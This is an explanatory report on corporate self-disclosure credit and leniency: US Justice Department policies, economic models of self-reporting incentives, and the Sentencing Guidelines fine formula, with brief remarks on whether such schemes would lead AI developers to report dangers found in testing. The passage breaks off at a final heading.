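# Self-disclosure credit and leniency in corporate enforcement, and whether they would lead AI developers to report

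## What self-disclosure credit is and when a company gains by reporting

Self-disclosure credit is the reduction in charges or penalties that an enforcer gives a company for reporting its own misconduct. To earn it, the company must report something the enforcer did not know and that the company had no legal duty to report. Lawyers call this a voluntary self-disclosure. Leniency is a broader term for any promised reduction to those who report themselves, but in antitrust law it means immunity for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to come forward. The US Department of Justice has run its antitrust leniency program since the early 1990s, and its Criminal Division has had a self-disclosure policy for other corporate crime since 2016. On 10 March 2026 the department adopted a single policy for all corporate crime except antitrust, according to *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate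 Enforcement Policy* (2026), a client memo from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

Governments make these offers because a company often knows about its own wrongdoing long before anyone else does, and because American law holds the company liable for it. Under the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, which guides federal prosecutors, a company is criminally liable for an employee's crime if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, even if company policy forbade the act. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares this strict rule with newer schemes that reduce a company's liability if it ran a compliance program or reported the wrongdoing to the government.

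Suppose a compliance officer discovers that a sales team paid bribes for two years to win contracts. The payments have stopped, and no prosecutor, journalist or competitor has heard of them. The directors can report the bribes to the Justice Department, or they can quietly discipline the team, tighten controls and hope nobody finds out. (An AI developer whose own tests reveal a danger that no regulator knows about faces a similar choice.) The likely outcome of each option depends on what prosecutors can do to a company and on what else happens once the bribery becomes known.

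### The possible outcomes

The harshest outcome is a criminal conviction, either at trial or through a guilty plea. Prosecutors generally want a plea to the most serious offense they can readily prove, along with fines, restitution to victims and compliance reforms. A convicted company may also lose its eligibility for government contracts or federal health programs, which would hurt some businesses more than the fine.

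Prosecutors can resolve a case without a conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file a charge but suspend it while the company meets set conditions, or a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), in which they file no charge while the company pays and meets set conditions. If the company breaks the terms, they can prosecute it. The Department of Justice treats both agreements as a middle ground for cases where a conviction would badly hurt employees, pensioners or customers who played no part in the crime. The mildest criminal outcome is a declination, a decision not to charge the company, usually on condition that it gives up its gains. Prosecutors can also leave the matter to a civil regulator. Some regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency, have their own voluntary disclosure programs.

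Self-disclosure earns a company a more lenient outcome. On its page *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, last updated in July 2026, the Justice Department promises to decline prosecution of a company that disclosed voluntarily, cooperated fully and fixed the problem, if there were no aggravating circumstances. The company must still hand over its profits from the misconduct and compensate victims. A company that cooperated and fixed the problem but does not qualify for a declination normally gets a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) of less than three years, with no outside monitor and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the range in the US Sentencing Guidelines. According to Cleary Gottlieb's memo, this second outcome is for companies with aggravating circumstances and for those that made a good-faith report that fails one of the conditions, which the department informally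 calls a "near miss". For all other companies, prosecutors decide case by case and can reduce the fine by at most 50%.

### A duty to report and a reward for reporting

A government that wants companies to report misconduct can require them to do so or offer reduced penalties if they do. The first method limits the second. The Department of Justice counts a disclosure as voluntary only if the company had no existing obligation to make it, whether from a regulation, a contract or an earlier settlement, and made it before an imminent threat of exposure or investigation. A company whose last settlement required it to report new violations therefore earns no self-disclosure credit for reporting one, though it can still earn credit for cooperating afterwards.

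The scope of this exclusion depends on its wording. The May 2025 version of the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, which the 2026 policy replaced, excluded only misconduct that the company already had to disclose to the Justice Department itself. Under that version, a company required to report only to another agency could arguably still have received credit.

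### The reporting condition

Four quantities decide whether reporting pays:

- F is the penalty if the enforcer catches the company.
- p is the detection probability, the chance that the enforcer learns of the conduct if the company stays silent.
- R is the penalty after reporting.
- C is the publicity cost, meaning what the company loses because the matter becomes known, apart from the enforcer's penalty: lawsuits, lost customers, investigations elsewhere.

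A company that reports pays R and C for certain. A silent company pays nothing if its luck holds, and F plus C if it does not, so silence costs p(F + C) on average. If the company cares only about average cost, it reports when

R + C < p(F + C)

Subtracting C from both sides gives the more useful form:

R < pF − (1 − p)C

The term pF is the penalty the company can expect if it stays silent. The term (1 − p)C is the cost of reporting voluntarily, which is the publicity cost multiplied by the chance that nobody would otherwise have found out.

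Economists usually start by assuming that C is zero. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection. The expected fine is $100, so offenders will report if the fine for doing so is $95 or even $99, and they expect to pay almost as much as before. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, had already identified two benefits of reporting for society: the enforcer spends less on finding offenders, and offenders face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

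Suppose F is $100 million and p is 0.2. If C is zero, the company reports whenever R is below $20 million. If C is $30 million, that threshold falls to $20 million − (0.8 × $30 million), or −$4 million. Even with complete forgiveness, reporting costs the company $30 million in publicity, while silence costs an average of 0.2 × $130 million, or $26 million. The enforcer would have to pay the company more than $4 million to get the report.

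In general, full forgiveness is enough only if C is smaller than F multiplied by p/(1 − p), the odds of detection. At a 20% detection probability the odds are one to four, so the publicity cost must be below $25 million, a quarter of the penalty. Even a declination falls short of full forgiveness, since the company gives up its profits from the misconduct. If the bribes in the example earned $15 million, R cannot go below $15 million, and the directors will not report if the publicity cost is above $6.25 million.

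Much therefore depends on the size of C. The best-known measurement comes from a study by Jonathan Karpoff, D. Scott Lee and Gerald Martin of 585 companies that US authorities disciplined for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. In a University of Washington account, Karpoff describes the legal penalties as only a small part of the total loss, most of which came from customers who left and from more expensive financing. Other violations may lose a company less business, because misstated accounts deceive the investors and lenders whose trust it needs, while many other violations harm strangers. If the pattern did hold everywhere, leniency would rarely work. The companies in the study had also been caught, and one that comes forward itself may keep some goodwill. If voluntary reporting cut the $30 million publicity cost to $15 million, reporting would pay at any R below $11 million.

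A company cannot count on secrecy. The Department of Justice publishes its agreements with companies on its website except in unusual circumstances, and under the 2025 Criminal Division policy it also made every declination public.

The decision to report depends on the directors' own estimate of p. Polinsky and Shavell point out that offenders act on the odds they perceive, which can be far from the true ones. The odds also change over time. *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, stresses that a company chooses when to report as well as whether. Directors who put p at 0.2 may stay silent. If an angry employee then resigns and they raise their estimate to 0.6, the ceiling on R rises from minus $4 million to $48 million. Reporting becomes attractive just as the enforcer is about to learn the facts anyway. This explains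 why the Justice Department insists on prompt disclosure, before any imminent threat of exposure.

### Three levers

An enforcer can encourage reports by lowering R, but only as far as zero. A lower R also reduces what future offenders expect to pay, so economists look for the highest R that still brings a report. If lowering R isn't enough, the enforcer has to change one of the other three quantities. The table starts from the failed case above and changes one figure at a time.

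| Change | F ($ million) | p | C ($ million) | Company reports if R is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.2 | 30 | −$4 million (never) |
| Raise the penalty for those who hide | 150 | 0.2 | 30 | $6 million |
| Raise the detection probability | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | $9 million |
| Lower the publicity cost | 100 | 0.2 | 10 | $12 million |

A legal duty to report belongs with the first of these changes, since it adds a penalty for silence to the penalty for the misconduct. If the law offers no credit in return, the added penalty has to be very large. In the same example, a company that obeys the duty pays the full $100 million and loses $30 million from the publicity, so the added penalty would have to exceed $520 million for silence to cost more on average. If the event broke no rule, the company loses only the $30 million from publicity by reporting, and an added penalty of just over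 $120 million is enough. Many companies obey reporting laws without doing this arithmetic, and these thresholds apply only to the ones that do.

Raising p increases the expected penalty and reduces the extra publicity cost of reporting. As p approaches 1, that extra cost disappears, and any discount is enough to make a company report. The 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog recommends mandatory monitoring, whistleblower programs and properly audited reporting obligations over large discounts for companies that come forward. All three measures can make detection more likely.

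Existing programs affect different variables. The Sentencing Guidelines, the Justice Department's declinations and the environmental audit policy mainly change R, and therefore the gap between the penalties for a company that reports and one that hides. Antitrust leniency raises p, since every member of a cartel must worry that another will confess first. Aviation safety reporting lowers C by keeping the reporter's name out of the record.

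### The company and the people who run it

So far this section has treated the company as a single decision-maker with a single set of costs. In practice, a handful of directors and executives decide whether to report, and some of them may have taken part in the misconduct or ignored it.

Those people can be worse off if the company reports, even when the company itself gains. The Department of Justice does not let a settlement with a company protect individuals, except in extraordinary circumstances or under approved policies such as antitrust leniency. To get full credit under the 2025 Criminal Division policy, a company had to supply evidence against its own staff by identifying everyone involved, whatever their seniority. It also had to discipline those responsible, including supervisors who failed in their oversight.

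Suppose an executive approved the bribes and owns 1% of the company. If C is zero and R is $10 million, reporting saves the company $10 million on average, and her share of that is $100,000. But reporting also raises her chance of facing prosecutors from one in five to near certainty.

Contracts can shift some of these costs between a company and its employees. Polinsky and Shavell note that it makes no difference whether the law fines the company or the employee if the two can agree on who pays. The argument fails when the employee's assets are smaller than the fine, and it doesn't apply to prison sentences, which can't be transferred.

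It is hard to say how often the people who decide whether to report are also the people at risk, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* notes that senior executives often play a leading role in large-scale corporate crime. It is somewhat reassuring that a large corporate penalty hurts these executives too, because their pay depends more on the company's value than a junior employee's does. However, the working paper *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* finds that where deterrence is weak and misconduct is profitable, stock-based compensation and insurance that shields managers from liability undermine enforcement against both companies and managers.

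The conflict is weakest when the people deciding whether to report arrived after the misconduct. A company that buys another and finds old bribes in the acquired company's books has little reason to protect the previous managers. It also has an incentive to report, because the Justice Department presumes it will decline to prosecute a buyer that reports what it found within about 180 days of closing the deal, cooperates, and fixes the problems within a year.

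## What economic models say about rewarding self-reports

Directors can use the reporting condition to work out whether reporting is in the company's interest. The offer may still not benefit the public, because a discount for reporting also lowers the expected penalty for breaking the law. Kaplow and Shavell showed in 1991 that an enforcer can avoid this problem by setting the discount correctly, but the offenders in their model are individuals who know what they did. Results are less encouraging in later models, where the offender is a company that has to search for its employees' offenses or that plans to profit from them.

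### A discount that costs no deterrence

Imagine a large number of people who could each commit a harmful act. Some would gain a lot from it and some only a little. The enforcer can't tell who has committed the act without examining people, which costs money, so it examines a random share p of them. An examination always reveals the truth, and an offender then pays F. There is no publicity cost, and everyone cares only about average cost. The argument has four steps:

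1. With no reporting scheme, a person commits the act if the benefit exceeds the expected penalty, pF.
2. The enforcer now offers to accept a penalty R from anyone who confesses, and promises not to examine them. It sets R equal to pF, so the smallest extra discount is enough to bring a confession.
3. Before the act, a would-be offender expects to pay pF either way. The same people therefore commit the same acts as before.
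4. People who did nothing have no reason to confess. The enforcer must keep examining the same share p of those who stay silent, because offenders confess only to avoid that risk. But it no longer has to examine the offenders.

Suppose 10,000 workshops can each save money by dumping solvent illegally, with savings spread evenly between $0 and $25,000. The fine is $200,000. Inspectors visit one workshop in ten, and each visit costs $5,000. The expected fine is therefore $20,000, so the 2,000 workshops that would save more than that dump their solvent.

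| | No reporting scheme | Confess and pay $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops that dump | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Inspections | 1,000 | 800 |
| Cost of inspections | $5 million | $4 million |
| Workshops that pay | 200 on average | 2,000 |
| Total penalties | $40 million on average | $40 million |

The enforcer saves 200 inspections, or $1 million, and nobody dumps more than before. The remaining 800 inspections never catch anyone, because every guilty workshop has already confessed. The enforcer still has to carry them out, and an agency under pressure to cut spending might find them hard to defend.

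Arun Malik published a parallel result for pollution control in 1993, showing that a regulator can audit firms less often if they report on themselves. Robert Innes later added that polluters who report themselves can start cleaning up at once, rather than possibly waiting until an inspector arrives.

The second gain that Kaplow and Shavell identified is lower risk. Without the scheme, 200 workshops pay $200,000 each and 1,800 pay nothing, whereas with it all 2,000 pay $20,000. People who dislike risk would pay more than $20,000 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing $200,000, so the enforcer can set the fine for reporting slightly higher without changing how many offend. Similarly, the threat of prison for those who hide can persuade offenders to confess and pay, so that nobody has to serve a sentence. The gain from lower risk is probably smaller for a large public company, whose shareholders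 can spread their risk across many investments, than for a small business or an individual executive.

Kaplow and Shavell also found that if examinations are expensive enough, the best policy without reporting may be not to enforce at all, but with reporting a small amount of enforcement is always worthwhile. When p is close to zero, R is too, so nearly everyone commits the act and confesses, and there is almost nobody left to examine.

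### How large the discount should be

Since R equals pF, the discount is (1 − p)F. The discount should be 90% for an offense with a 10% chance of detection, and 40% for one with a 60% chance. Kaplow and Shavell concluded that a suspect who confesses should get a large reduction if the police have little evidence and a small one if they already have a strong case. They thought actual discounts were often too small, given how rarely enforcers caught those who stayed silent.

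Weak evidence also changes R, the fine the enforcer should set for workshops that confess. Suppose inspectors miss 30% of the guilty workshops they visit and wrongly blame 5% of the innocent ones. A guilty workshop that stays silent now expects to pay $14,000, so the enforcer has to lower R to match. An innocent workshop expects to pay $1,000, so dumping adds only $13,000 to its expected penalties, and 4,800 workshops dump instead of 2,000. To restore the old level of deterrence, inspectors would have to visit about 15% of workshops. Kaplow and Shavell point out that confessions then become more valuable, because each confessing workshop would otherwise be more likely to need an inspection. At the 15% rate, reporting saves about 308 visits instead of 200, but it doesn't reduce innocent workshops' risk of being falsely accused.

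Offenders may also confess to a lesser offense than the one they committed. If the penalty for confessing is $20,000 for dumping solvent and $5,000 for a paperwork violation, dumpers would rather confess to the paperwork violation. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to still examine people who confess to minor offenses, though less often than those who confess to nothing, and to impose the maximum penalty on anyone found to have lied. If the maximum is $200,000, the enforcer has to examine 7.7% of those who report the paperwork violation, compared with 10% of those who report nothing. It doesn't need to examine those who confess to the most serious offense.

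The cost of handling confessions can cancel out the saving. The workshop scheme collects 2,000 payments instead of 200, so it saves money overall only if each payment costs the enforcer less than about $556 to process. Kaplow and Shavell note that the scheme would save nothing for traffic offenses, since the police would still have to watch the road for drivers who had not confessed. Corporate bribery and fraud fit the model better, because investigations are expensive and there may be no victim who knows enough to complain.

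### When the company has to search first

Many offenders don't confess. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some think they are unlikely to face a penalty, and others don't fully know what they did. Heavier penalties for false reports could push the second group to find out, but this may not be worthwhile. In the workshop example, each confession avoids a one-in-ten chance of a $5,000 inspection, which saves $500 on average. If a workshop has to spend $2,000 on tests to learn whether it broke the law, the tests cost more than its confession would save.

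Companies often belong to the second group. The offender is an employee, and the directors may know nothing until the company audits its own records or an employee speaks up. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that the ordinary rule of corporate liability can discourage companies from looking. Arlen and Kraakman restate the argument with an example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law, and the government detects each offense with a probability of one in five. With monitoring, only three do so, but the probability of detection rises to one in two, because the company's search leaves records that prosecutors can obtain or that staff may reveal. The company's expected cost is:

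- 5 × 1/5 × F = F without monitoring
- 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F with monitoring, plus the cost of the monitoring itself

Monitoring prevents two of the five offenses but still leaves the company worse off. A larger fine doesn't help, because it raises the expected fines with and without monitoring in proportion. To be worthwhile, monitoring would have to prevent at least four. An AI developer that tests its models for dangers could face the same problem if the results were used as evidence against it.

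Arlen and Kraakman call the two forces the deterrent effect and the liability enhancement effect. Even when the deterrent effect is larger, companies monitor too little. In a second version of the example, monitoring raises detection to one in three and cuts the number of offenses from five to two, so society avoids the harm from three offenses. A fine of three times the harm makes the expected penalty for a company that monitors equal the damage it causes, but monitoring then saves the company only as much as the harm from one offense. The fine would have to be nine times the harm for the company to save as much as society does. The company would then expect to pay three times the damage it causes, so it would produce too little and spend too much on other precautions.

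Employees may also not believe the company's warnings. Suppose it announces audits and this deters two of the five would-be offenders. The company then expects to pay 0.6F if it quietly skips the audits and 1.5F plus the cost of the audits if it carries them out. Employees who work this out will ignore the announcement. Threats to report are even less credible, because a report can't prevent an offense that has already happened and only adds to the company's liability. Arlen and Kraakman accept that a company with a reputation to protect may keep its word anyway. But a reputation for reporting is hard to build when employees can't see how many offenses the company found but didn't report.

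This argument depends on audits making prosecution more likely. If the government would find the offense anyway, as with an oil spill in a harbor, an audit does not increase the company's liability, and ordinary liability works well. Arlen and Kraakman would also keep ordinary liability where a company can stop misconduct by screening staff and changing how it pays them, without policing.

### High penalties, reduced but never to zero

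Prosecutors could encourage companies to search for wrongdoing by promising not to use the results against them, but Arlen and Kraakman doubt that this works. Once a company hands over an employee and the evidence, prosecutors know a crime took place, and the company has to trust them to ignore that knowledge and build any case against it from scratch. A legal privilege that keeps audit documents out of court altogether is more believable, but it also protects guilty employees.

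The enforcer could instead reduce the fine by just enough to cancel the effect of better detection. In the first example, the fine would fall to 0.4F for a company that monitors. Its expected penalty would be 0.6F, compared with F for a company that doesn't, so monitoring would save the company money if it cost less than 0.4F. Arlen and Kraakman knew of no legal system that did this. The method removes the penalty for searching but gives a company no reason to report what it finds.

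Their preferred remedy for most cases sets a high default penalty and reduces it for a company that monitors, investigates and reports. A company that does all three still pays a residual fine, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. Suppose each offense does $10 million of harm, and a company that monitors properly finds and reports half of them. The fine for each reported offense is $20 million. If three offenses occur, the company's expected fines total $30 million, which equals the harm.

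The default penalty then has to be high enough to make compliance cheaper. In the example, to make the company monitor, the default must exceed $30 million plus the cost of monitoring, because a company that doesn't monitor expects to pay the default once. If monitoring costs $5 million, a default of $36 million is enough. To make the company report an offense it has already found, the default must be much higher. If the directors think there is only a one-in-five chance that the government will learn of the offense some other way, the company expects to pay a fifth of the default on average by staying silent, so the default must exceed $100 million.

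A penalty that large may be more than the company can pay. Arlen and Kraakman cite a study by Mark Cohen, which found that 35.7% of the organizations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 couldn't afford to compensate for the harm they had done. Raising the default penalty wouldn't increase the amount a company in that position would pay.

The residual fine gives companies a reason to act against misconduct in ways other than monitoring, such as locking up the warehouse, checking new employees more carefully, or ending bonuses for quick profits. Courts can see whether a company reported a crime, but they cannot easily judge whether its pay scheme tempts people to commit one. A company that expects to pay for the harm will make that judgment itself. It will also include the cost in its prices, which discourages business that does more damage than it is worth. Full forgiveness removes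 both incentives for any company that reports.

The residual fine conflicts with the reporting condition, under which a company with high publicity costs may not report even if the penalty is zero. Arlen and Kraakman's formula partly accounts for this by counting the company's market losses toward the total, so $8 million in publicity costs would reduce a $20 million fine to $12 million. If market losses exceed $20 million, no fine is left to reduce, and only a higher default penalty or better detection can lead the company to report.

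Arlen and Kraakman judged that neither the US Sentencing Guidelines nor the states' audit privileges gave companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report. Their own remedy requires courts to make the difficult decision of how much monitoring is enough. If the standard is unclear, a company can't be sure that its efforts will earn a reduced penalty.

### Leniency for a company that profits from misconduct

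Arlen models a company that is a victim of its employees in the sense that it would prefer them to obey the law. In *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer model a company whose owners want the misconduct because it is profitable. Their 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog summarizes that paper, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

In the model, a manager divides a company's resources between a useful activity and a harmful one, and the owners set his pay so that he maximizes profit. In each period, there is a 40% chance that the enforcer discovers the misconduct. The fine is a share of all the profit from the misconduct so far, with interest. At the start of any period, the company can report, pay a discounted fine, and end the misconduct permanently, or it can stay silent and risk detection for another period. Because the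 fine keeps growing, a company that escapes detection eventually reports, when doing so is most profitable.

A discount therefore shortens the misconduct, because the company comes forward instead of waiting for the enforcer. It also makes the misconduct more profitable while it lasts, so the company does more of it. Admati and her coauthors proved that either effect can be larger. The figures below come from the numerical example in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*.

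| Full fine, as a share of profit from misconduct | Discount for reporting | Company reports in period | Resources spent on misconduct | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | None | Never | 5.9% | 7.9 |
| Two thirds | 50% | 3 | 15.9% | 9.2 |
| Two thirds | 90% | 3 | 25.4% | 11.6 |
| One third | None | Never | 20.0% | 14.6 |
| One third | 50% | 5 | 23.0% | 14.3 |
| One third | 90% | 4 | 27.8% | 14.5 |
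| One sixth | None | Never | 28.1% | 17.3 |
| One sixth | 50% | 8 | 28.5% | 17.2 |
| One sixth | 90% | 6 | 29.9% | 17.0 |

When the fine takes two thirds of the profit, a 50% discount raises total harm by 17% and a 90% discount raises it by 47%. When the fine is lower, discounts reduce harm, but by less than 2%. Doubling the fine from one third of the profit to two thirds, with no discount, cuts harm by 46%. Because these numbers are invented, they show that leniency can backfire but not how often it does.

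If the chance to break the law comes only once, a discount for reporting never reduces harm and may increase it. A discount induces reports by lowering the expected penalty, which also makes the offense more attractive. This is consistent with Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which the enforcer sets the penalty for those who report equal to the expected penalty for those who don't, so harm stays the same and only the cost of enforcement falls. A real enforcer doesn't know the probability of detecting each offense and tends to announce one discount for all of them. A flat 90% discount leaves the expected penalty unchanged for an offense with a 10% chance of detection, but cuts it by three quarters for one with a 40% chance.

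The model's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that even the full fine leaves the company with a profit. Admati and her coauthors defend this assumption with real cases, such as that of the utility PG&E, which paid $3.4 million in fines after pleading guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over wildfires. But even a declination normally takes away the profits, and in the model, a fine that takes them away ends the misconduct.

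That reply works only if the enforcer eventually catches everyone, as it does in the model. The paper cites an estimate by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales that only a third of frauds at large public companies are detected. At that rate, a company that gives up its profits only when caught keeps two thirds of them on average. Some offers are also more generous than a normal declination. Under a 2026 policy of the US Attorney for the Southern District of New York, a company that reports fraud can avoid prosecution, fines and forfeiture if it makes reasonable best efforts to compensate victims.

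The model also lets the company choose when to report, with no loss of credit for waiting. If only a report made after the first period earned the 50% discount, then with the same formulas and the two-thirds fine, total harm would be about 6.7, 15% less than with no discount. A 90% discount would still raise harm, to about 8.6, even with this deadline. The Justice Department's insistence on prompt disclosure therefore partly addresses the problem in the model, provided that prosecutors can tell when a company first knew.

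Admati and her coauthors also leave the cost of enforcement out of their model. They acknowledge that the savings Kaplow and Shavell describe are real and argue that governments must weigh them against any extra harm. They hold the probability of detection fixed as well, although an enforcer that saved money on investigations could spend it on finding more offenders.

They found similar results for discounts that reward compliance programs. With the two-thirds fine, a discount of up to 40% leads a company to adopt a program that raises the chance of detection from 40% to 60% in each period. Harm still rises from 7.1 to 8.7, because the lower fine encourages more misconduct. Requiring the same program without a discount would reduce harm to 5.1. With the one-third fine, the voluntary program reduces harm from 13.1 to 10.9, but a mandatory one would reduce it to 9.4.

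The model fits a company whose leaders plan the misconduct and expect to report it one day. It applies less to a company whose sales staff pay bribes that the directors would have forbidden. If leniency is generous, that company may spend too little on prevention, which is the danger Arlen and Kraakman identified.

### Rewarding the people inside the company

If publicity would do a company a lot of harm, an enforcer might have to pay it to report. Arlen and Kraakman reject such payments because they would be expensive, could prop up companies that ought to fail, and could allow a company to encourage its staff to break the law, profit from the offense and then collect a reward for reporting it.

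Rewards for individual employees avoid some of these problems. American law already pays people who report insider trading or fraud against the government. A discount for the company brings reports only by lowering what the company pays, whereas a reward for employees raises the probability of detection, which is p in Kaplow and Shavell's model. If rewards doubled that probability in the workshop example from 10% to 20%, the enforcer could raise the fine for workshops that confess from $20,000 to $40,000 and every offender would still confess. Fewer workshops would then dump.

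A heavy penalty for corporate silence can also lead innocent executives to report crimes. Arlen and Kraakman observe that managers whose pay depends on profits have a reason to disclose other people's crimes if hiding them would cost the company more than reporting them.

Owners can more easily defeat penalties aimed at managers. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* gives an example in which the manager faces a fine worth twice his pay. To make the misconduct worthwhile for him again, the owners would have to raise his share of the profits from 0.4% to almost 9.3%, which would cost them more than a sizable corporate fine. Promising to pay his fine is far cheaper. Delaware law excludes deliberate crimes from such cover, but only after a final court judgment, which is rare. Owners cannot protect him from prison this way, so the paper describes criminal liability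 for leaders as perhaps the strongest deterrent.

Pfleiderer has also proposed that companies with repeated offenses should have one director who earns a large reward if the company incurs no fines for misconduct and nothing extra when profits rise. This is meant to give someone on the board a strong reason to expose and stop misconduct. The director would also earn the reward if misconduct stayed hidden, so they would have to keep the reward even when the company is fined after reporting itself.

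## The US Sentencing Guidelines for organizations: points off the fine

Federal judges sentence companies using a formula that gives numerical credit for self-reporting. The US Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing rules for federal courts, put the formula into force on 1 November 1991. It made only two comprehensive changes in the next 26 years, according to Jackson and Grilli's *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*. An account on the commission's website describes the approach as one of "sticks" and "carrots". Companies that break the law face heavy fines and probably court supervision, but those that had a program to prevent crime, or that promptly reported it and cooperated, can have most of the fine removed.

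The formula sets both penalties in the reporting condition, F for a company that the government catches and R for one that comes forward. It also affects companies that never go to court, because prosecutors start from it when they negotiate a settlement.

### How a judge computes the fine

The rules are in chapter eight of the federal sentencing manual, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025). The judge first orders the company to repair the harm it caused, which does not count as punishment. The fine then takes four steps:

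1. The base fine is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain, or the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The table runs from $8,500 to $150 million.
2. The culpability score measures how much the company is to blame. It starts at 5, and the judge adds or subtracts points.
3. The score determines a minimum and a maximum multiplier.
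4. The base fine times each multiplier gives the bottom and top of the range. The judge picks a fine within it and adds any profit from the offense that the company has not already given up.

The judge must also weigh the general sentencing factors in federal law, cannot exceed the legal maximum, and may reduce the fine if paying it would threaten the company's survival.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
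| Starting score | 5 |
| Managers took part in the offense, condoned it or deliberately ignored it | +1 to +5, depending on their rank and the company's size |
| Similar misconduct in the past | +1 if within ten years, +2 if within five |
| The offense violated a court order or the terms of probation | +1 or +2 |
| Obstruction of justice | +3 |
| Effective compliance program | −3 |
| Reported the offense in time, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | −5 |
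| Cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | −2 |
| Accepted responsibility only | −1 |

A company can earn only one of the last three reductions. The full 5 points for management involvement apply if the company, or a unit of it, has at least 5,000 employees and either a senior leader was involved or managers throughout tolerated the offense.

A score of 10 or more gives a minimum multiplier of 2 and a maximum of 4. Each point below 10 lowers the minimum by 0.2 and the maximum by 0.4, down to 0.2 and 0.4 at a score of 1. At 0 or less, the multipliers are 0.05 and 0.2.

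The formula covers fraud, bribery, price-fixing, tax crimes and money laundering, among other offenses. It does not cover environmental crimes, for which the judge sets a fine under the general sentencing statute. Price-fixing has its own minimum for the multipliers, which limits how far a low score can reduce the fine.

### When a report counts

To earn the 5 points, a company must report the offense to an agency with authority over the matter. It must do so within a reasonably prompt time after learning of the offense and before there is an imminent threat of disclosure or of a government investigation. The company itself must direct the report, so it gets no credit for one that an employee makes alone.

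Cooperation must begin at essentially the same time as the company receives official notice of a criminal investigation. The company must tell investigators everything relevant it knows, and the main test is whether they could use the information to work out what happened and who was responsible. A guilty plea before trial, with a truthful admission, is usually strong evidence that a company accepts responsibility.

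The reduction for a compliance program also depends on reporting. To qualify, a company needs, among other things, board oversight, audits designed to detect crime, and a way for staff to report concerns without fear of retaliation. A program can still count as effective if it missed the offense, but the company loses the 3 points if it learned of the offense and unreasonably delayed reporting it. The company may take a reasonable time to investigate first, and it need not report if it reasonably concluded that there was no offense.

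A company normally loses the 3 points as well if a senior leader was involved. It can keep them only if the staff who run the program report directly to the board, the program found the offense before outsiders did or were likely to, the company reported promptly, and none of the program's staff took part in the offense.

Unlike the Justice Department's current policy, the sentencing rules do not exclude reports that a company was legally required to make, so a company could in principle earn the 5 points for making one to a regulator.

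### A worked example

Suppose a company with 6,000 employees commits a fraud with a base fine of $20 million, and its finance director approved the scheme. Its score is 5 plus 5, or 10. The table compares it with a company of the same size whose score stays at 5 because only junior staff were involved. Neither has a qualifying compliance program.

| What the company does | Score if the finance director was involved | Range ($ million) | Score if only junior staff were | Range ($ million) |
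|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests the case and loses | 10 | 40–80 | 5 | 20–40 |
| Pleads guilty and accepts responsibility | 9 | 36–72 | 4 | 16–32 |
| Also cooperates fully, but did not report in time | 8 | 32–64 | 3 | 12–24 |
| Reports in time, cooperates and accepts responsibility | 5 | 20–40 | 0 | 1–4 |

The same 5-point reduction halves the fine for the first company and cuts it by at least 90% for the second. If the first company also met the four conditions for keeping its compliance credit, its score would fall to 2 and its fine range to $8–16 million.

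A company with a bad record may gain much less from reporting. Suppose the first company also had a conviction for similar misconduct within the past five years and had violated a court order. Its score would be 14, but the multipliers stop rising at a score of 10. Reporting would lower the score to 9 and the fine range to $36–72 million, a saving of only 10%.

These figures come from the current table, which sets a base fine of $20 million for an offense at level 30. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) has adopted an inflation adjustment, due to take effect on 1 November 2026. It raises the base fine at that level to $25 million and the top of the table from $150 million to $200 million. The dollar thresholds that determine the offense level for fraud and bribery also go up, so not every company's fine will rise. The current table will still apply to offenses committed between November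 2015 and the end of October 2026.

### How often companies earn the credit

Very few convicted organizations have received either of the larger reductions. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), a review of the first thirty years, about 1.5% received the 5 points for reporting. Watnik (2023), in a compliance trade journal, cites the same review as finding that 10.4% of the organizations had a compliance program, but only 11, or 0.5%, received the 3 points for it. If both percentages have the same base, about one in twenty organizations with a program received the credit.

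In the 2025 fiscal year, federal courts sentenced 110 organizations, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission recorded use of the fine formula in only 36 of those cases. In the other 74, the judge did not apply the formula or the data were missing.

| Reduction, fiscal year 2025 | Organizations (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Reported the offense (5 points) | 0 |
| Cooperated (2 points) | 15 |
| Accepted responsibility only (1 point) | 14 |
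| None of these | 7 |
| Effective compliance program (3 points) | 1 |

Of the 36 organizations, 29 earned some credit for how they behaved once the government was involved, but none earned credit for self-reporting.

A company that reports and receives a declination or a non-prosecution agreement never reaches a sentencing judge, so it is missing from these counts, and they don't prove that companies never report. The compliance figures have a similar bias, because a company whose program works well may have no crime to be sentenced for. Still, judges almost never grant the sentencing credit for self-reporting, and a director deciding whether to report could find few examples of it.

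### Too little credit or too much

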